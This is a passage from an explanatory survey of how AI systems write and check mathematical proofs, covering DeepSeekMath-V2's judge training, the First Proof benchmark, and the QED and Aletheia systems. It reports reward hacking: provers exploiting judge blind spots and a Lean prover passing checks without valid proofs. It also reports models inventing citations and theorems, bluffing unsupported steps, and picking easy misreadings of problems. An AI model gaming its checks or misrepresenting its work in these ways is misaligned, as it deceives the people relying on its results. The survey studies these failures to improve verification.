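In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model with 685 billion parameters that writes proofs, looks for flaws in them and revises them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe teaching a model to judge proofs and then using its verdicts as rewards for writing better ones. The method requires the model to be better at checking proofs than at producing them, a difference called the generation-verification gap.

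### Why checking might be easier than proving

The idea that checking is easier than solving is older than language models. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects it with the distinction in memory research between recognising a fact and recalling it, and with the P versus NP question in computer science, which is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares a proof to a path from the assumptions to the conclusion. A reader only has to check that each step is valid, without having to find the path as the author did.

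This comparison suits formal proofs, which contain every step, better than prose proofs. A reader can reject a proof because of one bad step, but has to be right about every step to accept it correctly. Suppose a judge assesses each step correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. If one step of a 40-step proof is bad, the judge catches it 99% of the time. But if all 40 steps are sound, the judge accepts them all only 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰).

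A prose proof also leaves out steps, which the reader has to fill in. At the extreme, a "proof" that consists only of the claim that the result follows from standard arguments leaves the reader with the whole problem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* includes a theorem about an idealised model that checks a proof in modules. If each module is short and depends on only a few others, the amount of text the model needs for each check does not grow with the length of the proof. But someone first has to write those modules, including the steps the original proof left out.

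Shao and colleagues also base their argument on people's ability to find errors without a reference solution, as work on open problems requires. Models may not share this ability. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) studied a small model, Qwen3-8B, on problems it rarely or never solved. It often missed the errors in its own solutions but could find them when given a reference solution, because it then only had to compare the two. The researchers trained the model to produce the same assessments without the reference. On the easier of two problem sets, 20 rounds of criticism and revision led to a correct answer 27.4% of the time with the trained judge and 20.6% with the untrained one. Training can therefore supply some of the missing ability, at least for problems with final answers, the only kind they used.

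Shao and colleagues argue that reading a proof more times finds more errors, so a proof that survives many readings is more likely to be valid. However, rereading helps only with errors that the judge sometimes catches. When Mahdavi and colleagues used repeated readings to choose the best of several proofs, the choice improved up to about 32 readings per proof, but not beyond that.

Shao and colleagues go further and treat the effort needed to find a real flaw as a measure of a proof's quality. But a flaw can be hard to find either because the proof is nearly right or because the author has hidden the flaw well, and a prover that is rewarded when its proofs survive scrutiny can benefit from both.

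### Why the models began without a useful gap

Developers had trained most reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. Shao and colleagues argue that this doesn't teach a model to judge proofs, because a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. They report that such models often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. When they asked their own prover to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate judge easily found flaws. o3-mini similarly gave inflated marks to its own USAMO solutions.

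A judge that accepts nearly everything is useless for assigning rewards, because valid and invalid proofs get the same one. But Shao and colleagues do not measure how large the gap was at the start. A better prover would not automatically be a better judge, either. Kong and colleagues found that models that wrote better proofs caught more invalid proofs but were hardly better judges overall.

### Training the judge

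The researchers collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, mostly from olympiads and team selection tests. One of DeepSeek's models wrote proofs and revised them several times, because its first attempts tended to be short and full of errors. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions
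- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap

Under this standard, a proof that relies on a result from a paper can't score 1 unless it also proves that result, so most research papers would score below 1.

The judge saw each problem and proof without a reference solution, listed any flaws and gave a score. Training used reinforcement learning with the reward

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

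Here s is the experts' score and s′ is the judge's. R_format is 1 if the judge's report follows the required format and 0 otherwise. A judge that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 earns 0.5.

This reward doesn't depend on the judge's reasons. For example, the flawed proof that no group of order 12 is simple assumes wrongly that every such group has a subgroup of order 6. A judge could give the proof 0 because "a subgroup of index 2 need not be normal". That objection is false, since every subgroup of index 2 is normal, but the judge would still earn the full reward because the score is right.

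To prevent this, the experts also rated the judge's reports, and the researchers used the ratings to train a meta-verifier. It gives a report 0 if all the flaws listed are baseless and 0.5 if only some are. If all the flaws are real, or the report lists none, the rating is 1, unless the report is inaccurately worded or its score doesn't fit the flaws it lists, in which case it is 0.5. The judge's new reward was

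R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

In the group example, R_meta is 0, so the judge now earns nothing.

The meta-verifier ignores flaws that the judge missed. Its instructions are to treat a report that finds no errors as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious ones. Such a report still loses reward, because it scores the proof too high. But if a proof has two fatal flaws, a judge that finds only one can earn the full reward. The meta-verifier in AdvancedMathBench could detect omissions because it had the experts' list of errors. DeepSeek's version needs no such list, so it can also check reports on proofs that no expert has read.

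The average rating of the judge's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate. The ratings came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied the rewards, so they are weak evidence that experts would have seen the same improvement. Other evidence for the method is modest. When Kong and colleagues added a reward for good reasons, their judge's balanced F1 rose by less than three points. Wu and Raghunathan used GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's meta-verifier while training their small judge, and this made little difference to how many problems the model solved after revision. A meta-verifier trained on experts' ratings might have done better.

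### Rewarding the prover for admitting flaws

The researchers then trained a prover, starting from the judge. It writes a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, in the same format as the judge's reports. Its reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × R_self)

R_self = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

Here, s is the judge's score for the proof, s′ is the score the prover gives its own proof, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. The table shows some possible rewards when the format is right and R_meta is 1.

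| Judge's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that can't solve a problem gets a higher reward for reporting failure than for claiming success, but a valid proof gets a far higher reward than either. The prover can also raise both parts of its reward by finding and fixing flaws before it finishes.

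The formula rewards agreement with the judge, however, so it encourages honest self-assessment only when the judge is right. If the judge wrongly gives 1 to a proof with a fatal flaw, a prover that admits the flaw and scores itself 0 receives a reward of 0.76, while one that scores itself 1 receives 1.

### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the prover improved, its errors became subtler and the experts needed more time to find them. The researchers first helped the experts by showing them several of the judge's reports on each proof. They then automated the labelling:

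1. The judge writes many independent reports on a proof.
2. The meta-verifier reads each report that lists flaws several times, and confirms the report if most of its readings find the objections sound.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no report contains a confirmed flaw, the proof gets 1. In unclear cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

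Suppose the system requires two confirmed reports. If three reports give a proof a score of 0 and the meta-verifier confirms two of them, the label is 0. If the meta-verifier confirms only one, the case is unclear.

The new labels were used to train the next version of the judge, which was then used to train the next prover. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but don't give a rate of agreement. If every report misses a flaw, the proof gets the label 1, and training then teaches the judge to accept that kind of flaw.

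### Revision, search and contest results

To measure the benefit of revision, the researchers used 31 problems considered for the 2024 IMO. The model made 32 separate attempts at each problem and revised each attempt up to seven times, stopping early if it gave itself full marks. The average score rose substantially with more revisions. The proof that the model rated highest for each problem also scored well above the average, so its self-assessments helped it choose between proofs.

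DeepSeek's own judge scored this experiment and a comparison on 91 contest-style problems, in which DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area of mathematics tested. Only DeepSeek's model was trained with rewards from this line of judges, which may have given it an advantage unrelated to the quality of its proofs.

For the hardest contest problems, the model carried out a larger search. It wrote 64 proofs and read each one 64 times. It then took the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight reports from its readings, preferring reports that listed flaws. It wrote a revised proof for each pair, producing up to 512 new proofs per round. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 readings, or after 16 rounds. DeepSeek's mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

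| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score is 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. The experts' grades are better evidence than the judge's scores, but the experts worked for the model's developer, and the contests' official graders were not involved.

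The same experts also graded the model on IMO-ProofBench. The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* reports scores of 99.0% on the basic problems and 61.9% on the advanced ones, or about 80% overall. Qu and colleagues measured 57.9% on the whole benchmark, averaged over three runs. However, Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs in that test, and DeepSeek's figure is for the "Heavy" version of the model, so the difference doesn't show that DeepSeek's experts were generous.

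The contest results are weak evidence of how often the judge was wrong. The proofs of the 20 fully solved problems passed all 64 readings, and on the unsolved problems the model "typically" identified the real flaws in its proofs. Shao and colleagues don't report how many invalid proofs passed all 64, or how often the judge agreed with experts on valid and invalid proofs separately. Even if the judge had accepted exactly 20 proofs and all were valid, up to about one in seven of the proofs it accepts in the long run could be invalid.

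### A successor at the 2026 IMO

Some of the missing figures come from *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which describes an NVIDIA system that used three versions of the model Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, a version trained on examples generated by another DeepSeek model, and a version trained by reinforcement learning. The rewards for the reinforcement learning followed DeepSeek's design but left out the self-assessment, so the proof had a weight of 1 instead of 0.76.

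At the 2026 IMO, official graders gave the system 30 out of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. A system can therefore reach that level without being rewarded for self-assessment, though the researchers did not test whether such a reward would have helped.

They also measured how much revision helped, on a separate set of 30 problems. The version trained by reinforcement learning worked alone, and accepted a proof only if at least 60 readings were complete and all gave it full marks. It had accepted proofs for seven problems after the first round and for 23 after eight. A jury of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, none of which had taken part in the search, gave the 23 accepted proofs 152 of a possible 161 points, so most of the gain was real by their scoring.

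In the competition, the two specially trained versions each read a proof eight times and accepted it only if they gave it full marks all 16 times. The researchers compared this rule with others on 300 proofs chosen to include many difficult cases. They counted a proof as valid if the jury gave it 7 points.

| Judge and rule | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General release, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
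| Trained by reinforcement learning, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Trained on examples, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Rejecting 81% of the valid proofs suits a search, though it would be absurd for an examiner. A false acceptance ends work on the problem with an invalid proof, but a wrongly rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it if it finds nothing better.

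Of the 25 proofs that passed all 16 readings, the jury gave full marks to 23, 6 points to one and 0 to the other. The proof that got 0 relied on the assumption that the columns of a table could be rearranged without losing any cases, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. Each of the three versions of the model had given this proof full marks in all eight of its readings, so requiring more of those 24 readings to agree would not have exposed the error.

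NVIDIA's judges and the outside jury both gave too much credit to the system's solutions to Problems 3 and 6 of the IMO, which the official graders awarded one point each. This put the system's estimated total at about 32 instead of 30. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. The official graders gave full marks to the other four proofs, which the jury had accepted unanimously.

### What training a judge improves

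Training can make a judge stricter without making it better at mathematics. The judge that Mahdavi and colleagues trained on the Open Proof Corpus may be an example. They trained it with two different prompts, with these results on their 204 competition proofs:

| Prompt | Training | Accepted proofs that were valid | Valid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the Open Proof Corpus | Before | 23% | 100% |
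| From the Open Proof Corpus | After | 54% | 95% |
| Strict, step by step | Before | 58% | 87% |
| Strict, step by step | After | 50% | 96% |

The strict prompt without any training achieved about as much as training with the corpus prompt did. Training with the strict prompt made the judge slightly more lenient, and both versions ended up near the same balance. This supports the researchers' suspicion that the model had mainly learned where to set its threshold.

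A better threshold doesn't help a judge choose among proofs. If a judge rates three proofs 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 may prevent two false acceptances, but the top proof stays the same. Mahdavi and colleagues saw something like this when they had gpt-oss-120b assess a proof several times and then pick its own best assessment. The share of accepted proofs that were valid rose from 46% to 54%, while the share of valid proofs that the model accepted fell from 99% to 91%. But using these improved verdicts didn't make the model better at selecting the best of several proofs.

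Training can improve a judge's selection of proofs if it changes how the judge ranks them. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges of three sizes on about 20,900 proofs, most of them labelled by three models. The researchers kept only proofs on which five verdicts agreed, and spot-checked the labels by hand. On 238 new proofs, training raised the accuracy of the smallest judge, which has 8 billion parameters, from 71.6% to 76.8%, and that of the largest from 72.5% to 82.4%. In a test with 48 proofs for each of 18 problems, the smallest judge also became better at picking the best proof from a group.

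The variety of the training proofs seems to have mattered. OPC-R1-8B, the judge trained on the Open Proof Corpus, started from the same model but scored only 64.6% on the 238 proofs, lower than that model scored before the training. Yang and colleagues' smallest judge still accepted more than 40% of the invalid proofs with incomplete logic.

Their experiment also shows how rewarding judges only for correct verdicts can go wrong. Early in training, the judges tended to accept proofs, and their reports accepting a proof were much shorter than those rejecting one, which had to explain a flaw. A common training formula gives each report the same total weight, so each word of a short report counts for more. Acceptances that happened to be right therefore had a disproportionate effect on training, and the judges increasingly wrote short, superficial approvals. Weighting all words equally instead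 produced long, repetitive reports. Yang and colleagues used a mixture of the two. They also had another model reject incoherent reports, because a rambling report that happened to end with the right verdict would otherwise have earned a reward.

### Learning what the judge accepts

A prover rewarded by a judge learns to write proofs that the judge accepts, including invalid ones whose flaws the judge misses. Suppose that out of every 100 proofs a prover writes, 10 are valid, 10 have a flaw that the judge always misses, and 80 have flaws that it always catches. The judge accepts 10 of the 90 invalid proofs, a false acceptance rate of 11%. Training rewards both kinds of accepted proof equally. If the two kinds become more common at the same rate until the prover writes nothing else, half its proofs are invalid and the judge accepts all of them, so the false acceptance rate has risen to 100%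 although the judge has not changed. If the flawed proofs are easier to write than the valid ones, the prover may stop writing valid proofs altogether.

A judge's error rates on ordinary proofs therefore don't show how reliable it will be as a source of rewards. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models trained against an automatic checker can learn to satisfy it without doing the intended reasoning. Something similar can happen without training the prover. In Wu and Raghunathan's experiment, the scores the untrained judge gave kept rising over repeated revisions while the share of correct answers stagnated.

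Formal proofs reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the checks around the proof assistant can have loopholes. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that while a model was being trained to write Lean proofs, its pass rate rose sharply after about 80 steps because it had found ways to pass the checks without valid proofs. The developers added a program that inspects the structure of each proof, corrected the reward and resumed training from that point, which largely stopped the cheating. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) proposes screening model judges for such weaknesses before training begins.

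DeepSeek's main protection was to keep retraining the judge on the prover's newest proofs, so that the prover never faced the same judge for long. This works if whoever or whatever labels the proofs recognises the new flaws. While experts supplied the labels, they could catch errors that the judge had missed. In the last two rounds the labels came from the judge and the meta-verifier, so a flaw that both kept missing could survive. Labels from outside this loop, such as those produced with Lean, would help. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean to label the steps of 10,634 proofs, though only those that a model could write in both prose and Lean.

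Training against a fixed judge does not always cause visible cheating. Qu and colleagues first trained a model with 4 billion parameters to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained it further with rewards from gpt-oss-20b, which graded its proofs using detailed marking schemes. An experienced evaluator on the team reviewed a sample of the resulting proofs and found no clear sign that the model was exploiting Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the final tests. Gemini was occasionally a little generous, but its grades differed widely from the evaluator's on only one problem, where the evaluator found an algebraic error and too many gaps in a long calculation. This review didn't test whether the model had learned to exploit gpt-oss-20b, the judge it was trained against. That would have required comparing gpt-oss-20b's grades with human grades on proofs from before and after training.

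## Research proofs checked by models and experts: First Proof

Contest and textbook problems usually have known solutions, and many people can judge an attempt at one. A new research result may have only a handful of qualified readers, none of whom has seen a proof before. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians started First Proof to test AI systems on this kind of work. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) shared ten questions from their own research. They had short, unpublished proofs for all ten, which they kept encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions.

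The organisers did not grade the submissions in this first round. The early verdicts came from the people and companies that submitted the proofs, and from mathematicians discussing them online.

### OpenAI's verdict on its own proofs

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and posted the results on 14 February, as the organisers revealed the answers. According to Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that six of the ten proofs were probably correct. The same day, mathematicians pointed to possible gaps in at least one of those six.

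Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced the number to five: the proofs for questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. The company now believed that its proof for question 2 was incorrect, citing the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians, but it did not say what the error was. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, report that a different model-written proof for question 2, from the organisers' own tests, relied on a supposedly standard existence result that, according to the question's author, has never held. OpenAI's proof may contain a similar error, but this is only weak evidence that it does.

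OpenAI's first verdict drew on both ChatGPT, which helped check the proofs and improve their presentation, and experts, who commented on them. After some of these comments, staff asked the model to explain parts of a proof more fully. For some questions, people chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI's account doesn't separate ChatGPT's verdicts from the experts', so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT accepted the faulty proof or whether any expert checked the step that failed.

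In the organisers' own tests, AI systems confidently gave proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some first-round solutions nearly impossible to vet. It was also hard to tell how much people had helped the systems, so the organisers decided to run and grade the next round themselves.

### Thirty referees for 39 solutions

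*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four public systems on ten new problems between 28 May and 1 June. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The others were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times while working on a problem. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University led the work on one harness, ProofCouncil, and teams at UCLA and Princeton built the other two. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

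Thirty mathematicians graded the 39 solutions (ProofCouncil produced none for problem 6 because of a technical fault). Two or three experts in the relevant field read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They judged it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, or in need of major revisions, or they rejected it. An error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone having to check the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below "minor revisions", however poor its writing or citations.

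The table counts the first two ratings as a pass.

| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton harness | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. The UCLA harness passed on the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, at about 40 times the cost. The Princeton team reported that timeouts had corrupted parts of its run, so its harness may do better without them.

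The referees met at Harvard for two days and received modest research funding for the work. If all thirty worked both days, each solution took about a day and a half of expert time. In Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the organiser Lauren Williams calls grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task."

The referees spent a long time looking for a proof of one step in ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8. The solution cited two sources for the step, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees concluded that the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether the solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection, and the editors rejected it.

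This much expert attention is hard to provide on a large scale. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-written results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, three of the proofs were withdrawn and 14 others needed repairs. Reading the roughly 216 results without complete Lean proofs would take more than 300 days of expert time, at a day and a half each. For the results with complete Lean proofs, someone still has to confirm that the formal statements match the original problems.

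### What the systems' own checks missed

Abouzaid and colleagues published the systems' logs but did not count how often an internal check passed a proof that the referees failed. The solutions provide only indirect evidence of this. In at least five of the 22 that failed, the system acknowledged that its proof was incomplete. On problem 4, for example, ProofCouncil made some real progress and stated that it had not proved the main result. In other solutions, the systems presented false or unsupported steps as established facts.

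Problem 3 concerns nonnegative weights that add up to 1, each included independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the included weights add up to at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. The value p = 0.4 fails for three weights of 1/3, because the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two of them are included, and the probability of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4.

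The mathematicians who set the problem proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that it holds up to 1/3 but consider that very hard to prove. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness both tried to prove it up to 1/3, using similar pairs of lemmas. Both attributed the lemmas to papers that do not appear to contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's lemmas and rejected both solutions. Both systems used the same underlying model, which may explain why their lemmas were similar. The harness's additional work did not prevent the error.

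On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed an invented theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The theorem was essentially the statement that needed proof. All three referees noticed. In a subtler error on problem 5, ChatGPT cited a result as though it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning that any exceptions have total probability zero. For example, a number chosen at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being 1/2, but a theorem about every number in that range must still cover 1/2. The main difficulty in problem 5 was ruling out such exceptions.

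The referees found missing or incorrect references in six of ProofCouncil's nine solutions, even though the harnesses had tried to check their citations. The referees also noticed that solutions often covered routine steps in great detail but cited only "standard arguments" for the hardest step.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tested a simple way to detect unsupported claims of this kind. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, write eight proofs for three first-round questions. One question was whether two probability distributions were equivalent, meaning that they give probability zero to exactly the same events. In one attempt, the model falsely wrote that the first distribution was equivalent to a simpler one, called this "a fundamental result", and deduced the answer from it.

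Their program searched the proofs for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then used another model to judge whether each flagged claim was important and unsupported. It found such claims in four of the eight proofs, while researchers checking by hand found at least one in every proof. In most of the proofs the program missed, the model that wrote the proof had applied a real result whose conditions did not hold. A program that checks only whether a cited paper exists would also miss these errors.

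First Proof's third round, in October 2026, gave negative scores for wrong answers, so systems had a reason to withhold proofs they could not verify. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil used GPT-6 Astra along with models from Anthropic and Google. Referees considered the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and four of GPT-6 Astra's. Despite the penalty, every solution submitted by a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 contained major errors.

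### Separating an unproved step from a false one

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, by Yifeng Sun, describes an agent that has to justify every outside result a proof uses. The agent splits the proof into small steps and marks each one "open". It then tries to write out each step in more detail without changing the author's line of argument, and sorts what the step needs into three groups:

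- assumptions and earlier results from the proof itself
- substantial results from outside the proof
- routine background, such as basic algebra

In the step "a² is even, so a is even", the first group contains the facts that a is an integer and that a² is even. The second contains the theorem that an integer is even whenever its square is. The agent records every outside result in a ledger, where it must give a proof or a precise source and explain why the result applies. It must also track when an assumption stops applying, since an assumption made for one case of a proof, for example, can't be used in the next.

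The agent marks a step "verified" once it has justified everything the step uses. To mark a step "flawed", the agent must identify a specific false statement or invalid inference, then check whether the objection is real or only a quibble about wording. If the objection fails, the step becomes open again. A step that the agent can neither justify nor refute stays open.

The agent accepts a proof only if it verifies every step. It rejects a proof if it confirms a flaw, or if five attempts in a row bring no progress. A rejection can therefore mean either that the agent found an error or that it could not complete the check. The modular method in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* also checks a proof in pieces, but it rewrites the proof first, while Sun's agent keeps the original text of each step beside its own explanation.

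Recording only "accepted" or "rejected" hides this difference. *Viva La Vida* (2026), which examines failures in proof search by several agents, gives an example in which a system sent an incorrect proof to three model judges. Two rejected it on mathematical grounds. The third returned only a technical error, which the system stored as a rejection, so the record appeared to show that all three had judged the proof incorrect.

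Sun tested the agent on 21 proofs for first-round questions. Of the 11 valid proofs, nine came from Aletheia, a research system built by Google DeepMind, and two from OpenAI. The ten invalid proofs included OpenAI's proof for question 2. Sun compared the agent with three simpler judges that used the same model, GPT-5.4, and ran each judge three times. Rejecting an invalid proof counted as correct only if the judge also identified a faulty step.

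| Judge | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, ordinary prompt | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Whole proof, strict prompt | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| One sentence at a time | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Step-level agent | 8.0 | 10.0 |

The agent was the only judge that rejected every invalid proof, but the judge that read one sentence at a time also gave 18 correct verdicts out of 21. It was right about one more valid proof than the agent and one fewer invalid proof. The results suggest that close reading helps, but they are too few to show that tracking assumptions and citations adds much.

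All three simpler judges accepted one of Aletheia's invalid proofs for question 7. The proof used the rule that a shape covering another twice has twice its Euler characteristic. For a surface made of polygons, the Euler characteristic is vertices minus edges plus faces, so an octahedron has 6 − 12 + 8 = 2. Treating each pair of opposite points as a single point halves every count, giving a surface with 3 − 6 + 4 = 1, which the octahedron covers twice. The proof's contradiction depends on the assertion that the same rule holds for certain infinite shapes, where it can fail because there is no finite number of pieces to count.

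Sun then shortened this proof, added a missing assumption and gave it to the agent ten more times. The agent rejected it nine times, objecting that the step contradicted earlier statements. This was a poor reason, because a proof by contradiction is supposed to reach a contradiction.

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when asked simply to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that the model had seen material about First Proof during training, since the solutions were public. Sun did not test whether the better performance came from leaked material, the wording of the prompt or a stronger model.

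### When a convention decides the verdict

Two of the three valid proofs that the agent failed to accept were Aletheia's answers to question 10, which involves a kernel matrix K, a table of similarity scores between data points. K is given as positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀKv ≥ 0 for every vector v. The proofs take reciprocals of the diagonal entries, and the agent objected that these entries could be zero.

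Suppose that the data points are the numbers 0 and 1, and that the similarity of two points is their product. The matrix is then

| | Point 0 | Point 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Point 0** | 0 | 0 |
| **Point 1** | 0 | 1 |

For v = (a, b), vᵀKv equals b², which is never negative, so the matrix meets the condition. But its first diagonal entry is 0, which has no reciprocal, so the agent's objection is right under the definition as written.

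The experts who certified the proofs were relying on the convention that a kernel gives every point a positive similarity to itself, as typical kernels in this field do. For example, if the similarity of x and y is e^(−(x − y)²), every diagonal entry is 1. When the diagonal entries are positive, their reciprocals exist and the step is sound. An author could prevent the objection by adding one sentence that says these entries are positive.

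The third rejected proof, an answer to question 7, raised a similar problem. Specialists assume that the groups in the question can be represented by matrices, but the general definition doesn't guarantee this. The agent accepted the proof when Sun supplied the assumption together with a reference solution, so it's unclear whether the assumption alone would have been enough.

Making the agent less strict would not reliably solve this, because a judge that accepted every plausible unstated condition could also have accepted the false rule about Euler characteristics. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing which assumptions specialists in a field really make. The same difficulty arises when a model searches published papers for errors, because research papers contain many unstated assumptions.

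### When one model writes and checks

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and checks research proofs. It is a different project from QEDBench. In experiments while developing the system, the researchers noticed several problems with simpler arrangements, but they did not count or measure these problems.

A model that wrote and checked a proof in the same session tended to accept its own flawed arguments. Checking in a separate session hid the proof-writing session's reasoning from the judge, but the same model still often missed subtle flaws. Judges also missed important errors when they had to check the problem statement, citations, structure and individual steps at once. An and colleagues attribute this to the judge dividing its attention among too many checks.

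Sometimes the model proved a slightly different statement from the one it was given. It might add an assumption, weaken the conclusion or prove a special case. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Proving this for infinitely many even numbers takes only one line, because 2p = p + p for every prime p. That proof is correct, so a judge that checks only the reasoning will find no error.

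QED therefore uses separate agents for writing and checking, and divides the checking into two stages. The first compares the theorem word for word with the original problem and checks the citations and overall structure. The second examines each step, but only if the proof passes the first. *TCSAlgBench* later adapted some of these checks.

When An and colleagues tested the finished system with GPT-5.5, its checker accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts accepted all 17. The share of accepted proofs that were invalid was therefore zero. The researchers call this the false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of invalid proofs that were accepted. Even if the 17 proofs were independent, the long-run share of accepted proofs that are invalid could be as high as about 16%. The researchers don't say how many of the 197 rejected proofs were valid, so the checker may have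 achieved its record partly by rejecting valid proofs.

### What Aletheia's checker let through

Google DeepMind's Aletheia also separates writing from checking. One part of the system writes a solution, another looks for errors, and a third makes revisions. This continues until the checker approves a solution or the system reaches a limit. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model could recognise some of its earlier mistakes when it saw the final solution without the reasoning that produced it. The paper suggests that training may encourage a model to bluff while solving a problem, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion seem better supported than it is.

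In December 2025 the researchers gave Aletheia 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The checker let through solutions to 212 of them. Mathematicians then reviewed these solutions, with domain experts examining the most promising ones, and could classify 200 as correct or incorrect:

| Verdict | Solutions | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
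| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

So more than two-thirds of the classified solutions that the checker approved were wrong. Its approval was much more reliable on easier problems. A newer version of Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of 30 olympiad problems and scored 98.3% on them. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems and was right on more than 82% of those.

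This could have happened even if the checker was no worse at judging the Erdős proofs, because an accepted proof is less likely to be valid when valid proofs are rare. But the Erdős test also used a weaker base model, and harder proofs may contain subtler errors. Feng and colleagues do not report how often the checker rejected valid proofs.

The 50 correct answers to unintended questions are a separate problem. Feng and colleagues report that when a problem was ambiguous, the model tended to choose the easiest reading to answer, even if an expert would see at once that Erdős had not meant it. QED's word-for-word comparison could miss this, because the problem's wording might be unchanged. A checker would have to know the subject well enough to recognise that the easy reading made the question pointless.

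## Errors found in published papers: the MathArena search of arXiv

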